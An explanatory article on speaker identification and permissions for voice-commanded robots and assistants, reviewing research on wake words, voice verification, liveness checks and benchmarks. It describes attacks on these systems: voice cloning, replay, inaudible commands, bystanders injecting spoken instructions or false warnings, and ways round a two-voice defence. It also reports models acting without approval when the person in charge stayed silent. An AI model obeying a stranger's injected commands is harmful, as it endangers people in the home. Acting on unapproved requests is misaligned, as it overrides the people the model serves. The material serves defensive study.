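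The checks also have to finish before the system acts. In *Voice Agents*, a survey of systems that act on speech, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that such a system may start preparing an action while the speaker is still talking. They use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request the system can execute. A robot that identifies the speaker only after that point may already be moving its arm.

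### Was the speaker talking to the machine?

The usual method is a wake word, a fixed phrase such as the assistant's name. A small program listens for it constantly, and the rest of the system ignores everything until the program detects it. Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, put the precision of wake words above 99% under controlled conditions, so fewer than one activation in 100 is a mistake. But in a real room, people may say the phrase while talking to each other, and two robots may both answer to it.

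Saying a wake phrase before every request is tiresome, so some assistants accept follow-up requests without it. *Homebot* (2026), a prototype home assistant, has a mode that stays active until someone says an exit command such as "goodbye" or there is a long silence. In a mode like this, the assistant needs another way to tell requests from conversation, a task developers call device-directed, or addressed-speech, detection. One cue is that people tend to speak more loudly, slowly and deliberately to machines than to each other.

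*Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (Chi, Pesce and colleagues at Apple, 2025) measured how much harder it is to detect speech meant for the device without a wake word. It reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to ignore real requests as often as it accepts other speech. For the best small detector, this was 1.05% with a two-word wake phrase, 4.19% with a single word and 8.70% for follow-ups with no wake word. At 8.70%, about nine of every 100 remarks between people would reach the assistant as requests. A developer can make the detector stricter, but it will then ignore more of the owner's follow-ups.

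Even a good detector can't resolve every ambiguous remark, because "Turn that on" sounds much the same whether the speaker means it for a robot or a spouse. Kim, Anjum and colleagues at the company Attention Labs therefore combine the direction of the sound, the sound itself and the recent conversation. On the company's own English recordings, 11% of the speech their detector passed on was not meant for the device, and it missed 17% of real requests. Adding a camera reduced those figures to 3% and 7%. The system depended heavily on the recent conversation, although the researchers had deliberately included many ambiguous remarks. This might help a bystander who speaks just after the owner has spoken to the robot, because the system may be more likely to treat the next remark as another request.

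These detectors mainly prevent accidents. A stranger can say the robot's name and speak to it clearly, and a perfect detector would report that the stranger was talking to the robot.

### Whose voice is it?

Speaker verification starts with enrolment, in which the owner records a few samples. A program turns each sample into a list of numbers that describes the voice and changes as little as possible with the words. When someone gives a command, the program does the same with the new speech and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

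(e · v) ÷ (|e| × |v|) ≥ θ.

Here e describes the new speech and v describes the enrolled voice. The program accepts the speaker if the result, called the cosine similarity, reaches the threshold θ. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but rejects the owner more often, for example when they have a cold or shout from another room. A one-word command gives the program very little speech to compare.

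*Homebot* makes this comparison optionally, to tell family members apart for personalisation. A mistake there might bring up the wrong person's routine, whereas on a door lock it would let the wrong person in. A threshold that suits personalisation may therefore be far too lenient for a lock.

The right threshold also depends on who is likely to be speaking. Suppose a check accepts 95% of the owner's commands and 1% of everyone else's. If the owner is at home and gives 49 of every 50 commands, about one accepted command in 4,700 comes from someone else. When the owner is out, every accepted command comes from someone else, so a robot could ask for stronger proof if it detects that the owner's phone has left the house.

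Enrolment is itself a problem because, as Liu and colleagues object, many devices serve people who are only passing through. In a care home, for example, residents, nurses and visiting families all speak to the same machine. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) adds that speech interfaces work poorly amid noise and overlapping conversations, and that residents and carers can find constant listening intrusive.

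Speech-native models receive the voice as well as the words, but they appear to need special training to verify speakers without a separate program. *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on a task that combines recognising a speaker with rejecting fakes. Without special training, the models did little better than guessing. Training for the task closed the gap with conventional systems, although those still led in some respects.

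Lee and colleagues, whose earlier tests showed voice assistants merging an interrupter's words with the user's, found that training a model on examples of interruptions was not enough. The model learned to spot interruptions partly from the wording, such as a sentence that begins with "No", and neglected the change of voice. They then added recordings of a single voice speaking the same words, so that the model could get the right answer only from the sound.

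### Is the voice live and genuine?

Speaker verification compares sounds, so a good enough imitation can pass. An attacker can replay a recording of the owner or have a program generate new sentences in the owner's voice. According to *De-AntiFake* (2025), online services and free models now let people clone voices without special expertise.

Cloning a voice takes very little recorded speech. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) cloned each participant's voice in four ways, one of which used a single recorded sentence. Every clone scored above 0.70 on a speaker-verification model. Whether a system would accept a clone depends on its threshold, which might be higher than that. But a visitor could easily record one sentence from the owner on a phone.

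Liveness checks try to detect sound that came from a loudspeaker or a computer. Some look for physical evidence of a person speaking, and others for traces left by voice-generating software. Defences against inaudible commands can compare how strongly the sound reaches several microphones, since ultrasound weakens differently from speech. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of voice-driven agents that methods for proving a voice authentic may require enrolment, extra hardware or particular recording conditions. A check that works on a phone held near the mouth may not work on a robot across the room.

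A bystander passes any liveness check because they are speaking live in their own voice, but speaker verification should stop them. An attacker with a clone of the owner's voice may pass speaker verification and fail the liveness check, so a robot that has to resist both kinds of attacker needs both checks.

### Why a prompt cannot check a voice

Steinberg and Gal tested a simple defense against their most effective false warnings: telling the planner to obey only registered voices. The models still stopped in 57.8% of trials, down from 67.6%. The stopping rate fell from 71% to 39% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 70% to 41% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 45% to 57% for InternVL3.5 and from 84% to 94% for Qwen3-VL.

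A planner that receives only a transcript can guess from the wording whether the speaker's voice is registered, treat every voice as registered, or treat none as registered. Since the models differed so much, they may have been guessing in different ways.

Labeling the speakers for the models did not help much either. In another version of the test, the log marked the owner's speech as verified and the attacker's as unknown, as if a voice check had already run. Averaged over all the warnings and prompts, the four models stopped about 9% of the time with these labels and just under 10% without them. With the labels, InternVL3.5 stopped less than half as often, but Gemini and Qwen stopped slightly more often. Only one of the seven prompts mentioned registered voices, so this does not show how well labels would work alongside a clear rule about them. It does suggest that the planner can disregard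 a label, so software outside the planner would have to enforce it, either by withholding the stranger's words or by blocking the resulting action.

### Comparing the voices in the room

Liu and colleagues built a defence that needs no enrolled voice. It assumes that the person talking to the device is the rightful user and looks for a second person speaking at the same time. It works in four steps:

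1. A program splits the recording into two tracks and treats the dominant one as the user.
2. It drops the second track if that is too quiet compared with the first.
3. It compares the voices on the two tracks by cosine similarity, with a threshold that varies with their relative loudness.
4. A speech recogniser transcribes the second track, to rule out laughter, interjections and other sounds that are not instructions.

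The defence blocks the request only if the second track is loud enough, belongs to a different speaker and contains meaningful words.

It detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the kind. The average attack success rate across the ten kinds in the benchmark fell from 49.4% to 13.9%. Instructions in a foreign language, which are closer to what a person could say aloud than most of the other kinds, still worked 29.0% of the time, down from 72.4%. Separating the voices worked better than written warnings in the prompt on the one model where the researchers tried both.

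The number of false alarms varied with the background noise. The researchers mixed harmless requests with recorded noise, using 200 requests for each location. The defence blocked none at a station, one in street traffic, two on a bus and three in a park, but 28 (14%) in a cafeteria and 70 (35%) in a small meeting room where several people were talking. A family kitchen at dinner time is probably more like the meeting room than the park.

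Even at the low rates, most alarms would be false because attacks are rare. If ten of every 10,000 requests involved an attack and the defence caught all ten, it would also block about 150 harmless requests in the park, or about 3,500 in the meeting room. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm when the defence detects a second voice, but they acknowledge that this would be a real nuisance.

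They also say that the defence is less reliable if the attacker replays the user's own voice or clones it well. A bystander can get past it more easily by speaking alone while the owner is silent, because the recording then has only one voice and the defence has nothing to compare it with. A stranger who talks much more loudly than the owner might also end up on the track that the program treats as the user's. The method protects a conversation already under way, but a robot would still need enrolled voices or some other proof of identity the rest of the time.

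### What may this person order?

Computer systems usually handle permissions by role, with an administrator listing what each role may order and who holds it. *AgentRob* (2026), which describes robots that people command through posts on an internet forum, proposes using the forum's existing roles. Only accounts with an operator role could post commands, while any account could read the robot's reports. The forum's login identifies who is giving a command, whereas a robot that takes spoken orders has to identify the person from their voice.

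Access rules can be built into a robot's software. *SoK* (2025), a security review of humanoid robots, describes rules placed on the message channels that carry recognised speech and remote-control signals in a TIAGo service robot. The rules blocked unauthorised commands in roughly 0.8 to 1.2 seconds. That is fast enough to cancel an errand to the kitchen, but a robot already moving could reach someone beside it in that time. Rules on a channel also can't distinguish the owner from a guest if both voices arrive through the same channel. Wang and colleagues found that existing controls on what an agent may do rarely take the speaker's identity into account.

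*Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of family healthcare robots, calls research on access control for home robots "currently quite limited". Strict controls suit a factory or laboratory, but in a home several people need to use the robot without changing each other's settings. The study also raises the possibility of domestic abuse, in which one member of the household uses the robot to control or harm another. The abuser might be the registered owner, so giving the owner unlimited authority could keep strangers from misusing the robot but might not protect a partner whom the owner is abusing.

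### Tests with more than one speaker

Models have become fairly good at applying rules about authority when they know who is who. Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MSI-Bench* with scripted scenes in which two or three synthetic voices talk to each other and to an assistant. In 96 of the English scenes, someone asks for an action that another person controls. The other person has approved it, rejected it or not decided, so the assistant should do exactly what they approved, refuse, or check with them first.

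In a separate test, the researchers cut scenes off while the people were still talking only to each other. The correct response was silence.

| Model | Passed authority scenes | Answered before anyone addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2.1, highest reasoning setting | 86.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT Realtime 2.1, medium setting | 81.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT Audio 1.5 | 78.1% | 52.4% |
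| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 63.5% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 4-12B | 42.7% | 85.9% |

Because the test had only 96 scenes, the ten-point gap between the best model and Gemini 3.1 Pro could partly be chance. Scores in the second column vary much more and do not follow those in the first. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most restrained model, for example, but four configurations did better on authority. Finished assistants may interrupt less than these models do, since a product could add a separate detector that checks whether speech is addressed to the assistant.

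To find out why models failed, Xiong and colleagues replaced the audio with a transcript that named each speaker. Gemma 4-12B improved from 42.7% to 84.4% on the authority scenes, so most of its errors had come from confusing who said what. The two Gemini models gained at most about ten percentage points and still failed between 10% and 22% of the scenes in the two categories retested. Their remaining errors came from reasoning about authority, so better audio processing would not fix them.

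One of those mistakes was treating silence as consent. When the person in charge had not said yes or no, the open models went ahead anyway in 28.6% of cases with sound and 33.3% with transcripts. This matters a great deal for bystanders, because an owner in the next room who hasn't heard a guest's request can't object to it.

*From Intent to Action*, the September 2026 benchmark of car commands, tests judgments about permission using written cases rather than speech. In 161 of its 202 cases, the system should do something other than carry out the command at once. For example, when a passenger in a parked car asks it to unlock all the doors, it should ask for confirmation.

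GPT-4o and Gemini 3.6 Flash each wrongly executed two of the 161 commands (1.2%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly executed three (1.9%). Two small Llama models did worse, at 3.7% and 13.7%. The one that scored 3.7% also refused 17 of the 41 commands it should have carried out, so it was not especially good at judging authority. When the researchers replaced its detailed rules with general advice to be safe, it executed nothing wrongly but refused all 41. They concluded that even the best models need separate software to check permissions before the car acts.

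The benchmark supplies the speaker's role and says whether the system has authenticated them, and in a real car errors in that information could easily outweigh the model's own. Suppose a car mistakes a child for the driver one time in ten and does whatever the driver asks. Even with a model that errs only 1.9% of the time, it would wrongly obey the child about

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.019 ≈ 12%

of the time. Replacing the model with a perfect one would lower this only to 10%.

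### What robots on sale do with a voice

1X says NEO recognises when someone is addressing it, but that is only one of the four checks, and a guest who speaks to NEO passes it. In the 2024 trials of Unitree's Go2, possession of the phone helped identify the owner. BT6's 2026 set-up, in which the robot dog reacted to speech in the room, had no such safeguard.

Model suppliers largely leave it to product developers to identify speakers and decide who may command the system. OpenAI, for example, leaves permissions for GPT-Live to the developer's application. Google requires people to agree before its robot planner collects their voices. This is sensible for privacy but hard to reconcile with voice checks, because a robot has to process a stranger's voice to recognize it as a stranger's.

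### A guest, a child and an owner

Suppose a household robot hears three orders, "stop", "fetch a knife" and "unlock the door", from each of three people. A cautious owner might set it up like this:

| Speaker | "Stop" | "Fetch a knife" | "Unlock the door" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Stops at once | Fetches it after a voice check | Unlocks it after a voice check and a tap on the owner's phone |
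| Guest | Stops at once | Asks the owner | Asks the owner |
| Child | Stops at once | Declines and tells an adult | Asks the owner |

This follows a simple rule: anyone may stop the robot, but only some people may start a risky action. The strongest argument for treating "stop" differently is that every check sometimes fails the right person. If each of the four checks wrongly rejects the owner 5% of the time, independently of the others, the owner gets through all of them only

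0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of the time. Having to repeat a request to unlock the door is annoying. Having to repeat "stop" while the robot presses someone against a wall could be disastrous.

The harm from mistaken identity also differs by column. Stopping is unaffected. Handing a knife to a guest mistaken for the owner is usually harmless, since guests who help with the cooking are normally given knives anyway. Handing one to a child mistaken for the owner is more dangerous. A separate rule against giving knives to anyone who looks or sounds like a child would prevent some of these errors without identifying anybody. With the door, the message on the owner's phone protects them even from a perfect clone of their voice, provided that they read it before tapping.

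The owner may also delegate. If the owner says a guest can use the back door, the robot should open the back door for the guest and leave the front door locked. MSI-Bench tests this kind of limited approval, and the best model failed about one in seven authority scenes.

The exemption for "stop" must cover only commands to halt the robot's physical movement, because commands such as "stop watching the baby" and "stop the burglar alarm" can be risky to obey. The robot must also be able to halt safely. A humanoid that is in mid-step or supporting a patient may not be able to do so by freezing.

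The robot also needs a rule for who can restart it after it stops. If only the owner can, a guest who stops it as a joke could leave it idle until the owner comes home. But if anyone can, the child could restart it while an adult is still clearing broken glass from the floor. A reasonable compromise would let anyone in the house restart a harmless task but require the owner or another authorised adult to restart a risky one.

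The other half of the rule depends on a list of risky actions, which can never be complete, because even carrying a pan is risky if it is full of hot oil and a toddler is on the floor. The robot therefore still needs to check its surroundings, even when the owner gives the order.

### What safety standards say

Ordinary machine safety already follows a similar rule. Anyone within reach of a factory machine can normally press its emergency stop, and releasing the button does not restart the machine. *AgentRob* recommends that robots also have a hardware stop that overrides any software command. In a home, such a button should work for everyone, including people the owner doesn't want using it.

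Steinberg and Gal point to two robot standards, ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO/TS 15066 for robots that work alongside people. Both set physical safety requirements, but neither covers attacks on a language model through the meaning of ordinary words. A robot could probably meet their limits on force and speed and still follow a stranger's orders.

One principle in the standards makes false warnings more effective. Steinberg and Gal write that, under ISO 10218 and IEC 61508 (a general standard for electronic safety systems), a safety system should give more weight to several independent signs of danger than to one. The models they tested seemed to reason similarly, stopping more often when the log held different warnings than when it repeated the same one. But all of those warnings came from a single attacker, and the transcript did not show this.

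Comparing voices could help here even if no speakers are enrolled, because a robot could recognise that three alarms came from the same person without knowing who that person is. It could still halt for the first alarm, as the rule requires, and then count the other two as repeats from the same witness.
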